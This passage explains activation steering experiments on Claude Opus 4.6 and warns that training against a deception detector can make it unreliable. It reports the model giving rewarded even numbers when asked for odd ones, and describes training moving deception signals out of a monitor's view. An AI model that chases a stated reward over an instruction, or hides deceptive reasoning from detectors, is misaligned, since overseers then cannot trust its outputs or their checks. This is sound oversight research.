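Steering, or changing the activations directly, avoids the search over inputs but doesn't always work as intended either. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of its activations to mention a mouse and turned the edited text back into activations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time, and some of the lines were strange. In another experiment, they told the model that even numbers would earn a reward and then asked for an odd number, and it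 almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often than a random change of activations did. Both results show that the activations influence the output, but they don't show that developers can set a model's goals this way.

Training a model against a detector can also make the detector unreliable. If developers penalise activation of a deception unit, training can lower the penalty by making the model more honest or by moving the information about deception to other units, and the penalty doesn't show which has happened. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's method, raises this worry about rewarding models for descriptions that look harmless. Developers who want to keep using a detector as a check should therefore leave it out of the training reward.
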